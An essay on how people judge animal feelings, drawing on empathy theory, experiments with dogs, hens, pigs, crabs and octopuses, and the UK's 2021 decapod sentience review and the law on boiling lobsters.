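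Costello also regards a refusal to imagine as a moral failing. She says the horror of the Nazi death camps was that the killers refused to think themselves into the place of their victims. Many cruel people may refuse in this way, but imagination makes people kinder only if they already care about what they imagine. Mayes's Cyrus is aware of his victims' suffering and enjoys that awareness.

### Empathy by the animal's own lights

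The philosopher Lori Gruen gives imagination a smaller role in *Entangled Empathy* (2015). She describes empathy as caring attention to another's well-being that combines feeling with thinking. In her account, people notice an animal's condition and imagine being in its position. They then step back and ask how the situation affects this particular animal, which may require learning how its species normally lives, what has happened to it before and what its temperament is like. Gruen wants them to understand how the animal's life is going from its own perspective, not how they would feel in its place.

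Stepping back from our own point of view helps us care for an animal that perceives differently. A keeper who found a bat in a storeroom and only imagined herself in its position, upside down in the dark, might turn on the lights and try to make it lie on a blanket. If she learned about bats, she would leave it hanging in the dark and check the room for ultrasonic noise.

A critic might say that the keeper needed only the facts about bats and could have skipped the imagining. Carruthers himself thought that sympathy can rest entirely on an outsider's understanding of a creature's situation. Gruen can answer that people rarely bother to learn about an animal they feel nothing for. This claim about motivation could be true even if the keeper learned nothing reliable about the bat by imagining its life.

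As a motive, though, empathy is biased. Carruthers remarked in 1989 that it is hard to suppress our sympathy for an animal in severe pain, "especially a cuddly one". The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy works like a spotlight, making us care about the individuals it falls on and neglect everyone else. It falls most readily on those who are attractive or similar to us. Lobsters are neither, and a restaurant may boil hundreds of them in a week. A guest who relied on empathy alone would probably do more for one whimpering puppy than for all of them, even if each lobster suffered as much as the puppy.

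Gruen's method can correct some of this, because a person can learn to notice signs of distress that mean nothing to her at first. But it works best with animals that someone can get to know individually, such as the chimpanzees Gruen writes about, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this with a tank of lobsters. Bloom would rather people rely on reasoning and a more detached compassion. That would be fairer to the lobsters, though a person who has never felt for any animal may see no reason to start reasoning about them.

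### Evidence, motive or neither

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the guest's reaction when she pictures herself in the pot and recoils. In 1989, Carruthers thought her reaction was neither evidence that the lobster suffers nor a good motive for helping it, and that she ought to set it aside whenever acting on it would require other people to give up something important. By 1999, he thought that picturing herself in the pot could make her too sure that the lobster is conscious or, if she became convinced that it was not, too sure that nothing bad was happening to it. He thought she could still be right to sympathise because the lobster is not getting what it wants, even though she can't picture that.

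Costello would accept the guest's reaction as both evidence and motive. Gruen would accept it as a motive, and as a first guess that the guest has to check against what people know about lobsters. Dung's defence of introspection gives the reaction a narrower use as evidence. The guest can confirm, by remembering a scald of her own, that such a state is bad for whoever is in it, but not that the lobster is in one. Kammerer would let her rely on the memory much less and tell her to find out what the lobster wants.

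## Mistakes people make when they judge an animal's state

When researchers changed the scene around a dog but kept its behaviour the same, people changed their minds about how the dog felt. This happened even though people who judge dogs seem much better placed than the guest in the kitchen, who has little to go on except a thrashing lobster and a pot of boiling water. Dogs have faces and voices, and many of us have lived with one.

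### A leash and a vacuum cleaner

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University published these experiments in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2025). Molinaro filmed Oliver, her family's 14-year-old pointer-beagle cross, with her father. In some clips, her father did things Oliver was likely to enjoy, such as showing him his leash or a toy. In others, he gently scolded Oliver or showed him a cat. Molinaro then made a second version of each clip that showed only Oliver against a black background.

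Hundreds of undergraduates watched the clips. They rated only how good or bad Oliver felt (valence) and how excited he was (arousal). South Seattle Emerald's *Dogs are 'Man's Best Friend,' but Can We Ever Truly Know How* (2025) explains that they didn't have to pick emotions from a list. According to the NZ Herald, students who saw the whole scene rated him happier in the pleasant situations than in the unpleasant ones, while students who saw only Oliver rated him equally happy in both.

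In a second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne spliced clips together so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to one thing when he had been reacting to another. In one pair of clips, described in ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?*, his movements were identical, but viewers said he was agitated when he appeared to be looking at a vacuum cleaner and happy and calm when he appeared to be looking at his leash. Most viewers believed they were judging his behaviour and not the background, according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*. So asking people how they reached a judgement may not reveal what they based it on.

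Wynne's conclusion that there was "no evidence at all that people actually see the dog" is stronger than the experiments support. They involved one dog in mild situations, and Wynne himself thought people would probably notice intense terror and might do better with their own dogs.

Molinaro and Wynne didn't measure what Oliver, the dog in the clips, felt. They classed his state as good or bad by what was happening to him, as the viewers did. Perhaps an old dog doesn't much mind a gentle scolding from someone he has known for years. If so, the students who saw him alone on a black background may have given the clips similar ratings because he felt much the same in all of them. The experiments show that people's ratings follow the situation, but not how often those ratings are wrong.

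Judging by the situation is often sensible. Vacuum cleaners do upset many dogs, and in ordinary life we aren't watching edited footage. But this approach can mislead us when a dog reacts unusually or when nothing in view explains its state, as when a dog with a toothache lies on a comfortable sofa beside a full bowl. The guest may also be judging the lobster by its situation. She knows what boiling water would do to her, and she might call the lobster's state agony whether it thrashed or lay still. She could still be right, but her confidence would come more from the boiling water than from anything she saw the lobster do.

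Owners can misread a dog's "guilty look." In *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009), the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz had 14 owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. When they came back, she told them whether the dog had obeyed, sometimes falsely, and they scolded any dog they thought had eaten the treat. The dogs looked guilty when scolded, whether or not they had eaten it. An owner who takes that look for guilt may feel entitled to keep scolding, although the dog may just be afraid of the owner.

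It isn't clear how much experience helps. Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012), in *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, showed 2,163 people videos of dogs that professionals had already classed as happy or fearful. People with more experience of dogs were better at identifying the fearful ones, but not the happy ones. But among the students who watched Oliver, those who knew dogs better were less likely to say that he felt bad. The fearful dogs in the videos may have shown their fear more plainly than Oliver did. The study also used the professionals' judgements as the correct answers, so the experienced viewers may partly have learned to agree with other dog people.

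Most people find cats harder to read. In a test with 6,329 people, each participant watched 20 short clips of cats' faces and said whether the cat was in a good or a bad state. Participants averaged just under 12 right answers, when guessing would average 10. About one person in eight got at least 15 right, so cats' faces do show signs of their state that most people miss.

### Sad dogs and cheerful viewers

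In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) went on to test whether a viewer's mood affects how a dog seems to feel. They added two more dogs and used nine clips of 8 to 15 seconds, three of each dog: one with something it was supposed to like, one with something it was supposed to dislike, and one at rest or waiting. Before watching, students looked at seven pictures chosen to put them in a good, neutral or bad mood. They then rated each dog's valence and arousal from 1 to 10.

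In the first of two experiments by Molinaro and Wynne, students looked at pictures of people, landscapes and objects, then rated dogs in clips. The pictures changed the students' moods a great deal, but the 291 students included in the analysis gave the dogs similar ratings whichever pictures they had seen. In the second experiment, 296 new students looked at pictures of dogs instead. Students who had seen cheerful pictures rated the dogs in the clips as *sadder* than students who had seen upsetting pictures did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people in a good mood usually see more happiness in other people's faces.

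The effect was small. The pictures students had seen accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their valence ratings, but 77 per cent of the variation in their own moods. The clearest difference was in the clips of dogs at rest. Ratings of the dogs in supposedly bad states did not differ significantly between groups, nor did ratings of arousal or the students' descriptions in their own words. These results give little reason to fear that a cheerful keeper will overlook a dog in obvious distress.

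Mood may not be the cause. The upsetting pictures in the first experiment left students feeling just as low as those in the second, but had no effect on how they rated the dogs. Perhaps a photograph of a miserable dog makes the next dog look better off by comparison. Molinaro and Wynne discuss contrast effects of this kind from research on people, but think no existing account fully fits their results. In the experiments with Oliver, by contrast, Faunalytics reports that viewers in a better mood rated him as happier. Nobody can yet predict which way a given person's mood will bias her judgment.

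Molinaro and Wynne relied on owners to tell them what would please or upset each dog, so the dogs' real states are unknown here too. *Modifying the Attention Bias Test to Assess the Emotional State of Dogs* notes that most research on animal emotions also depends on human interpretations of what an animal may be feeling, which may bias the conclusions.

### Harms outside human senses

The bat in the noisy storeroom was worse off than Oliver. People watching Oliver could see the vacuum cleaner, but the bat's keeper couldn't hear the noise that might be hurting it. The storeroom was hypothetical, but real laboratories contain plenty of noise that their staff can't hear.

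In *Environmental Ultrasound in Laboratories and Animal Houses* (1988), Gillian Sales and colleagues tested 39 sources of sound and found that 24 produced ultrasound, meaning frequencies above about 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing. Some of these, such as cleaning equipment, were noisy to people as well, but others, including computer screens and oscilloscopes, seemed silent. Rats and mice hear well above 20 kilohertz and call to each other at those frequencies, so a rat in a quiet office might have had a screen whining beside it all day. The survey measured the noise, not the animals' reactions, so it shows how easily people could miss a harm but not how bad the harm was.

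Ordinary fluorescent lamps flicker 100 times a second in Britain and 120 times in the United States. People stop seeing flicker at about 60 times a second, but many birds can see it at higher rates. In *Light, Vision and the Welfare of Poultry*, Prescott, Wathes and Jarvis (2003) complain that farmers' lighting systems suit human vision and poultry production but ignore the needs of the birds' own vision.

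Researchers had linked 100-hertz fluorescent lamps to eyestrain, headaches and migraine in people, even though people can't see them flicker. This gave Greenwood, Smith and colleagues reason to suspect a problem for starlings too, which they investigated in *Does the flicker frequency of fluorescent lighting affect the welfare of captive European starlings?* (2004). They offered wild-caught starlings a choice between these lamps and lamps that flickered more than 30,000 times a second, too fast for any animal to see. The starlings preferred the faster lamps. But when the researchers kept birds under one kind or the other for 6 or 14 days, they found no difference in the level of a stress hormone in the birds' blood.

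Other effects on starlings are easier to see. *Myoclonus induced by cathode ray tube screens and low-frequency lighting* describes a single starling whose muscles were much more likely to jerk under a 100-hertz lamp than under one that flickered 100,000 times a second. In another experiment, females ranked possible mates consistently under fast-flickering lamps but not under slow ones, and individual females chose different males under the two kinds of light. This suggests that the slow lamps changed how the males looked to them, but it doesn't show that the females suffered.

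Hens don't seem to mind flickering lamps, so it would be a mistake to conclude that such lamps torment all birds. *The preferences of hens for compact fluorescent over incandescent* (1992) reports an experiment in which hens could move between a room with fluorescent lamps and a room with ordinary bulbs. They spent 73 per cent of their time under the fluorescent lamps. Fluorescent lamps also differ from bulbs in colour, so the hens might have put up with the flicker because they liked something else about the light. But in 1996 researchers compared fast-flickering and slow-flickering fluorescent lamps directly, and the hens had no preference. These results suggest that hens either don't see the flicker or don't find it unpleasant.

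Rodents also have a keener sense of smell than people. For *Olfactory Exposure to Males, Including Men, Causes Stress and Related Analgesia in Rodents* (2014), Robert Sorge, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues injected mice with an irritant that inflames tissue and scored how much they grimaced. The mice grimaced less when a man sat in the room than when it was empty, but a woman's presence did not have this effect. A T-shirt that a man had worn overnight had the same effect as the man himself, so the cause was his smell. The mice grimaced less because the smell caused a kind of stress that suppresses pain, not because it comforted them. Their stress hormones rose about as much as if someone had shut them in a tube for 15 minutes or made them swim for three.

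A man who judged these mice by their faces would therefore see less pain than they would have felt without him. He would have no reason to suspect that he was frightening them, since he can't smell what they smell. Unlike Oliver's viewers, someone who watches a live animal may change the state she is trying to judge.

Things that people can easily see can also distress mice. Laboratory staff have long picked mice up by the base of the tail, which takes a second or two and leaves no injury. In *Taming Anxiety in Laboratory Mice* (2010), Jane Hurst and Rebecca West compared this with scooping mice up in open hands or letting them walk into a clear plastic tunnel and lifting the tunnel. They measured how long each mouse voluntarily spent near the handler. Mice that had been lifted in the tunnel or open hands approached the handler, while those lifted by the tail kept away. The tail-handled mice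 also ventured less onto the exposed arms of a raised maze, which researchers treat as a sign of anxiety.

People overlooked how being picked up by the tail affects a mouse, though they needed no special sense to see it dangling. They have no tails, and nothing in their own lives is much like a giant hand coming down from above. The handling was also so brief and routine that it hardly seemed important, but a laboratory mouse may go through it every time someone cleans its cage.

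### Too much suffering and too little

People can wrongly conclude that an animal is suffering or that it isn't. Someone who reads that lamps flicker may picture a strobe light and feel sorry for hens that aren't bothered by the flicker. They may also pity a kangaroo rat on a floor heated to 45°C, which the animal may not mind. The same mistake is possible with the naked mole-rat, an almost hairless rodent that lives in crowded burrows with stale air. Thomas Park and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Inflammatory Pain Insensitivity in the African Naked Mole-Rat*, injected its paw with acid or with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. Mice lick the paw vigorously after these injections, but the mole-rats hardly licked it. They did react to pinching and heat, so it would also be wrong to conclude that nothing hurts them.

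The technician who can't hear the ultrasound coming from a screen makes the opposite mistake. De Waal's word "anthropodenial" doesn't quite describe her, because it implies a refusal to see, whereas she may be willing to believe that mice suffer and would switch off the screen at once if she could hear it.

Both mistakes can come from the same method. A person imagines herself in the animal's place and assumes the same things bother the animal as would bother her. She therefore sees suffering that isn't there when something would hurt only her, and misses real suffering when something hurts only the animal. Caring more doesn't help. If she imagines the acid in her own hand more vividly, she becomes surer that the mole-rat is in pain, and however much she cares, she can't hear the ultrasound in a laboratory that seems quiet to her.

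The second mistake is forgetting that an animal experiences the world differently from us. Jesús Rivas and Gordon Burghardt (2002), who study snakes, called this "anthropomorphism by omission". People are usually accused of anthropomorphism for ascribing human feelings to an animal, but Rivas and Burghardt pointed out that forgetting this difference also treats the animal as human. On this view, a scientist who says nothing about a bird's feelings is still being anthropomorphic if he lights the aviary for his own eyes.

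People sometimes misjudge an animal because they apply what they know about its species without checking whether it is true of that animal at that moment. The students who thought Oliver was happy about the leash were relying on what they knew about dogs in general, and were presumably not imagining that they would enjoy a leash themselves. Even people who know a great deal about a species can make this mistake.

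People are also more likely to discover a false alarm than a missed harm. If a campaigner says that the lamps torment hens, a farmer who would have to pay for new ones has good reason to ask for evidence. But nobody investigates a harm that nobody suspects, so it can last an animal's whole life. The harms that people already recognise are therefore probably a biased sample that overrepresents those that would also hurt a person.

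Wrongly concluding that an animal is suffering can do harm. A keeper who warms an animal that prefers the cold may make it ill, and a laboratory that spends money on unnecessary lamps for its hens has less to spend on what they need. An unfounded charge of cruelty is also unfair to the person accused.

People deserve less blame for a harm they had little reason to know about. A technician in 1970 who lifted mice by the tail made them anxious, but he had little reason to know it, and it would be harsh to call him cruel or even negligent. A laboratory manager who has read Hurst and West but doesn't want to buy tunnels is more like the egg farmer who knows that his hens suffer.

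### Critical anthropomorphism

Burghardt proposed in 1985 that, despite these mistakes, scientists should keep guessing what animals feel but treat their guesses as hypotheses. He called this critical anthropomorphism. A scientist may use her own feelings and intuitions, and even identify with the animal, to form an idea of its state. She combines this with what she knows about the animal's senses, natural history and past behaviour to predict what it will do if the idea is right, then tests the prediction.

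A threatened hognose snake may roll onto its back, let its mouth hang open and lie still as if dead. A person playing dead would watch the attacker and get up when it seemed safe. If the snake is doing something similar, it should take longer to recover while a possible predator is watching. In 1988 Burghardt and Harry Greene timed how long young snakes took to recover while a person stood nearby and stared at them, while the person looked away, and while nobody was there. The snakes took longest under the stare and recovered fastest when alone.

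The human comparison led to a prediction that could have failed. If the snakes had recovered equally fast in all three conditions, Burghardt and Greene would have had to give up the idea that the snakes were keeping watch. The results don't show that the snakes were afraid, since an animal might monitor a predator without feeling anything. Researchers can use critical anthropomorphism to test what an animal detects and how it responds, but they need further argument to show whether it feels anything when it responds.

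The research on lamps supports Burghardt's proposal quite well. People get headaches under lamps that flicker at 100 hertz, so it was reasonable to suspect that birds were uncomfortable too. The starlings' choices supported this suspicion, but the hens' did not. Researchers might never have tested the starlings if they had refused to reason from people to birds, but they still needed the tests because that reasoning was wrong about the hens.

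Critical anthropomorphism helps less with ultrasound and the smell of men, because a person who imagines being in the room has no guess to test. She has to start with what the animal can detect and ask what in the room might affect it, which she can do without picturing the animal's experience. Burghardt would include this step in his method, since he wanted scientists to use everything they know about the animal. But then the hypothesis, like the test, sometimes comes from biology rather than from the human guess the method is named after.

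The experiments with Oliver support the proposal only indirectly. They suggest that people treat their guesses as observations, which is a good reason to test those guesses. But testing a guess about Oliver requires evidence of his state that doesn't come from another person's reading of the scene. A researcher could give him a way out of the room and see whether he leaves when the vacuum cleaner appears.

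The cook can make the same mistakes before he lights the stove. Suppose he feels sorry for his lobster and puts it in a bucket of clean, cool tap water until dinner. A person might find that pleasant on a hot day, but a lobster is a sea animal that copes poorly with a large drop in the salt around it, and fresh water will eventually kill it. If lobsters can suffer, the bucket may hurt it for much longer than the boiling water would. He could avoid this by finding out what kind of water lobsters live in, without having to imagine how fresh water feels to them.

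## What animals' own choices and bodily responses show

Animal welfare scientists try to judge whether a wire floor hurts a hen without relying on how they imagine it would feel to stand on it barefoot. They offer her two floors and record where she spends her time. Then they make the floor she prefers harder to reach and see what she will put up with to get there. Her choices can also mislead them, though for different reasons than their imaginations would.

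### Hens and cage floors

In 1965 a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell reported to the British government on animals in intensive farming. One of its complaints was that farmers used "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting, for the floors of hens' cages. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, quote the committee's view that "the bird's foot is not well adapted to grip" this netting. The committee recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead.

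Eight years later, Hughes and Black tested this on hens. They divided cages into two sections with different floors and recorded how long the hens spent on each. The materials included chicken wire, a coarse rectangular mesh and perforated steel. Overall, the hens preferred the chicken wire.

The hens' choices contradicted the committee, but only mildly. Fraser and Matthews report that the hens had no strong preference for or aversion to any of the floors. The experiment didn't test the committee's claim about grip, since a floor can feel comfortable and still be bad for the feet. A hen that prefers one metal floor to another might also like wood shavings far better than either.

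In August 1966, the agriculture minister Fred Peart told Parliament that the committee had based its standards on its own judgements of the animals' interests (Hansard, 1966). Science could not yet support those judgements, and the committee expected that some might soon need revision. Peart refused to impose most of the detailed standards by law, because farmers would have had to spend a great deal on housing that might turn out to be wrong. He promised codes of practice instead.

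The ethologist W. H. Thorpe, a member of the committee, had suggested a way to improve on such judgements. He described some African buffalo that people had captured in Kenya, kept in pens for a while, and released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they came back and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office. Unlike most farm animals, these buffalo knew both ways of living, so Thorpe reasoned that people could fairly "ask" them which they preferred.

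In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins tested which housing hens prefer. She first let hens move freely between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen, and they showed no preference. Dawkins suggested that the two may not have seemed very different to them. When she offered a choice between the cage and an outdoor run, the hens preferred the run. Hens that had lived in cages chose the cage at first, but according to Fraser and Matthews, a few minutes in the run were enough to change their choice.

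Dawkins then tested whether hens cared more about space or flooring. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978), hens preferred a large cage to a small one and a grass floor to a wire one. Given a choice between a small cage with grass and a larger cage with wire, they went into the small one. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens entered cages where they could hardly turn round if that let them reach litter, the loose material in which they scratch and bathe.

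Someone who imagines being shut in a cage thinks first of how little room there is, and may not think of the floor at all, because people don't bathe in dust. Dawkins's hens cared about both, and apparently more about the floor. This 1981 result doesn't make cramped cages acceptable, since the same hens preferred more space when the floors were alike. The earlier work from 1977 is puzzling, because the indoor pen that failed to attract hens had wood shavings on its floor. Fraser and Matthews point out that time spent in a place is a crude measure of preference, as hens may visit a place they like less just to check on it.

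### What an animal will pay

Fraser and Matthews note that a preference may be as slight as a person's for grapes over cherries or as strong as her preference for a house over a dungeon. Simple choice tests can detect very slight preferences because the same animals face both options at the same time and in nearly the same place, so little else varies. This sensitivity is also a weakness, since a statistically convincing result may concern something the animal hardly minds going without.

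To measure how strongly hens want to dust-bathe, Dawkins compared that desire with hunger, which people understand better. She trained hens to choose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter. She tested them when they had just had access to food, after 3 hours without it, and after 12 hours. The results suggested that the hens wanted to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat after 3 hours without food. A keeper can therefore judge roughly how much a hen on a wire floor is missing without knowing what a dust bath feels like.

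Another method comes from economics. A shopper who goes on buying nearly as much bread when the price rises probably needs bread, whereas she may give up cherries. Economists express this as the elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount obtained ÷ percentage change in price

Animals have no money, so researchers measure their demand for something by varying the effort or time needed to get it, instead of a price. Suppose the effort required rises by 50 per cent. If an animal then obtains 5 per cent less, the elasticity is −0.1, and economists call the demand inelastic. If it obtains 75 per cent less, the elasticity is −1.5 and the demand is elastic.

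In 1994 Matthews and Ladewig had pigs press a plate with their noses for rewards. As the number of presses required for food rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more and kept getting a fairly constant amount. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to make up for the increase, and got less contact. Their demand for food was therefore less elastic than their demand for contact. But each reward was a separate period of contact, and a pig might value one such period much less than a life spent with other pigs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a pig minds living alone.

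Dawkins gave hens access to food and litter for only part of the day, in two adjoining cages, so that time in the litter was time away from the food. With eight hours of access, the hens spent a good deal of it in the litter, but with only two, they cut down on litter to eat.

Researchers can also measure how hard an animal tries to avoid something. In the 1980s some vets claimed that a pulsed electric current, which holds a sheep still, made shearing and similar procedures less distressing. Jeffrey Rushen trained sheep to move along a runway to a pen, where he restrained them with or without the current. Over repeated trials, the sheep given the current became harder to move along the runway than the others. They had apparently found the experience worse, even though they looked calmer while being handled.

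### When a choice misleads

How much pigs like straw depends on what they are doing and on the conditions. Fraser found mixed results, which further work explained. Pigs are keen on straw for rooting, but don't much care whether there is any by the feeder. They seek it out for resting when the air is cool and avoid it when the air is warm. A sow wants straw much more just before giving birth, when she would normally build a nest.

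The apparatus can also affect the result. In one experiment, sows about to give birth favoured the narrowest of three stalls, and in another they strongly favoured the widest. The stalls in the first experiment had solid walls and open ends, so the narrow one hid a sow better and she could walk straight through it. In the second experiment, she had to back out. Neither result shows by itself how much room sows like. The task an animal has to do to get something matters as well. Hens naturally peck to get food and walk to get more room, so a hen that doesn't peck a key to enlarge her cage may not have connected the two.

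Animals can also choose things that are bad for them. A farmer may use a trap-nest, which a hen can enter but can't leave until somebody lets her out. Hens keep using these nests, though it can mean hours without food, water or company. The biologist Ian Duncan argued that they may still mind being trapped. When she enters, a hen wants somewhere to lay, and she may be unable to weigh that against the hours of confinement that follow.

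Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but they fail to avoid dangerous amounts of phenol or selenium, presumably because they can't detect them. A keeper who let fish choose their own water would therefore protect them from copper but not from phenol or selenium. Choice is a better guide for the caged bat in the noisy storeroom, because bats hear ultrasound. If its keeper gave it a second room and it always left the noisy one, she would learn of a problem she couldn't hear herself.

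Fraser and Matthews recommend keeping to the kinds of choice that a species evolved to make and that the individual is used to making. This is good advice for designing a henhouse, but it doesn't address the doubt about whether lobsters feel anything. Moths fly toward lamps and plants grow toward windows, and few people would take either as evidence of feeling. An animal's preferences help to show what makes it feel better or worse if we already accept that it is sentient, but they can't settle whether it is. For that question, researchers need experiments that are harder for an unfeeling creature to pass.

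### Painkillers, shells and a chamber to avoid

A reflex can pull a limb away from harm without any feeling, as happens below a severed spinal cord. Experimenters therefore check whether an injury changes what the animal does later or elsewhere, especially when it has to choose.

Farmers have bred meat chickens to grow so fast that many go lame. In an experiment published in 2000, Danbury and colleagues trained lame and healthy birds to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, then let them eat as much of either as they liked. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet. The drug also improved their walking. The lame birds probably weren't just attracted to its taste, since healthy birds ate less of it. The obvious explanation is that their legs hurt and they had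 learned which feed helped. They may have learned only which feed made walking easier, but if the lameness didn't bother them, it is unclear why the lamest birds chose the drugged feed most.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave some crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some of the shocked crabs came out, which is dangerous because their abdomens are soft. They were more likely to abandon shells of a less preferred species. When the researchers later offered a new shell to the shocked crabs that had stayed in theirs, these crabs approached it sooner and inspected it for less time before moving in than unshocked crabs did. In later work, Elwood and Barry Magee found that shocked crabs were less likely to leave their shells when the water carried the smell of a predator.

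If leaving were a fixed reflex, the quality of the shell should have made no difference. The crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the loss of the shell. But an engineer could build a machine that compared one number for the shock with another for the shell and left when the first was higher, and nobody would think it was in pain. The same data therefore fit incompatible conclusions, a problem called underdetermination. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that crabs have only reflexes, but weaker evidence that they feel.

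Robyn Crook modelled her 2021 octopus experiment on pain tests for rats and mice. She let each octopus move among differently patterned chambers and noted which one it preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and confined the animal in its preferred chamber. When it could choose again later, it avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not avoid theirs.

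To test relief, Crook also gave a local anaesthetic, lidocaine, to octopuses that had received the acid and shut them in a chamber they hadn't preferred. Afterwards they favoured that chamber. Lidocaine had no such effect on uninjured octopuses, so the injured ones weren't simply drawn to the drug. The injured animals also stripped away skin at the injection site with their beaks. Recordings showed long-lasting activity in nerves between the arm and the brain after the injection, and lidocaine silenced it.

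The octopus's preference for a place where the pain had stopped is better evidence than a flinch, because an octopus that only pulled its arm away would have no reason to prefer that place. The chamber test also resembles one in which rats avoided the dark half of a box until researchers destroyed the anterior cingulate cortex. Octopuses have no such region, so if they do mind the acid, some other part of their nervous system must be responsible.

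### Optimistic and pessimistic hens

A hen kept on a bare floor may feel a little worse for months without any sudden event, such as an injury or a shock, that would make her pull away. To detect such a low mood, researchers borrowed an idea from human psychology. Anxious or depressed people tend to take an unclear remark or expression as bad news, so an animal that treats an unclear signal as bad news may be in a low mood too.

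In *Assessing animal welfare*, Paul, Browne and colleagues used such a judgement bias test on hens. They kept 60 birds in groups of five. Half lived in the kind of pen that most hens had preferred in earlier research, with deep wood shavings, a dust bath, high perches and daily treats such as sweetcorn or a heated pad. The others had a smaller pen with a wire floor, no dust bath and four hours of white noise a day. They also had a mild fright twice each weekday, such as a recording of barking dogs or a plastic toy lowered on a string.

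Twenty-four of the hens learned to peck an orange circle of one shade on a screen, which earned them a mealworm, and to leave a circle of another shade alone, because pecking it brought a puff of air. In the tests, the researchers occasionally showed circles of in-between shades. A hen that pecked these was acting as if she expected a mealworm, which the researchers interpreted as the more optimistic response.

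The hens in the good pens were no more optimistic than those in the bad ones. At the end of the study, each hen made seven choices between a pen like her own and the middling kind she had started in. About three-quarters of the hens from the good pens chose their own kind, as did a quarter of those from the bad pens. Hens that preferred their own kind of pen, good or bad, had pecked more of the in-between circles than the others after six weeks in it, but the difference was no longer significant after 24 weeks. None of the links between judgement and preference remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers had made, some of which would have appeared significant by chance.

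Other measures in the study agreed somewhat better. During gentle handling, the hearts of the hens from the good pens beat 309 times a minute on average, compared with 330 for the others. The hens from the good pens also had stiffer leg bones and foraged more on the ground, as expected, since the others had only wire to scratch. But in one test after six weeks, they were less likely to jump down from a high perch for mealworms, which might mean that they were in worse condition or just that they had enough treats in their pens.

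Paul and colleagues concluded that their measures had not converged on a single state of welfare, not that hens have no moods or that judgement tests are useless. In earlier studies, hens were more optimistic in the warm rooms they preferred than in cold ones, and chicks were more pessimistic after a dose of stress hormone. But other researchers found no difference between hens in bare and enriched pens. For now, a keeper would learn more about whether her hens are content by letting them choose their housing than by testing their optimism.

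### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

No single experiment shows that a crab or an octopus is sentient, so a British government review tried to combine what scientists had found. A team at the London School of Economics under the philosopher Jonathan Birch published it in November 2021. According to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*, the team analysed more than 300 studies. It judged each group of animals by eight criteria:

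- The animal has nociceptors.
- It has brain regions that bring together information from different sources.
- Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
- Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to harmful stimuli.
- It trades off avoiding harm against getting something it wants, as the hermit crabs did.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by guarding or tending a wound.
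- It learns to associate harm with other things, which goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
- It values painkillers or anaesthetics when it is injured, as Crook's octopuses seemed to.

The team rated its confidence that a group met each criterion. It called the evidence of sentience very strong if it had high or very high confidence that the group met seven or more criteria, strong for five or six, and substantial for three or four.

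Octopuses came out with very strong evidence. True crabs, such as the edible crab, had strong evidence, and lobsters and crayfish had substantial evidence. The difference between crabs and lobsters may say more about scientists than about the animals, because a group can score only on criteria that someone has tested. The team warned against reading a low score as evidence that an animal feels nothing, and recommended that the law should treat all decapod crustaceans alike. (Decapods are the ten-legged crustaceans, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns.)

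The eight criteria concern pain far more than pleasure. An animal could meet all of them and feel little or no pleasure, and a keeper couldn't use them to work out what a caged octopus misses. But the criteria are directly relevant to the lobster in the pot, because the guest objects that boiling hurts it.

### The Sentience Act and the boiling pot

When the government commissioned the review, its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill covered only vertebrates. After the review appeared, the government added decapod crustaceans and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Parliament passed the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* in that form.

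The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers properly considered how a policy might affect the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must then reply to Parliament. The Act places no duties on cooks. It also left the definition of "animal" in the Animal Welfare Act 2006 unchanged, so the offence of causing unnecessary suffering still doesn't cover lobsters. In 2026 two campaign groups were asking the public to help change this, through Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad*.

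The 2021 review had gone further than the Act. It recommended banning several ways of killing decapods without first stunning them electrically, wherever a more humane method was available. These included boiling them alive and putting marine species in fresh water. A cook who put a lobster in tap water out of pity would therefore be using one of these methods.

On 22 December 2025 the government published an animal welfare strategy for England, which says that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill these animals. The strategy also promised guidance on which killing methods meet existing legal welfare requirements, according to Il Fatto Alimentare's *Benessere animale, stop alla bollitura di aragoste vive in Inghilterra*. The strategy is not a law, and early in 2026 Plant Based News still described a ban as expected but not guaranteed, with no clear plan for enforcing one.

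Wales has taken a similar position. In *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*, Neve quotes a Welsh Government letter saying that boiling animals alive "is not considered an acceptable method of slaughter". Welsh regulations from 2014 already forbid causing an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering when killing it, but campaigners thought it unclear whether this covered lobsters. The government has asked the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises ministers in England, Scotland and Wales, for an independent opinion on how people treat decapods from capture onwards.

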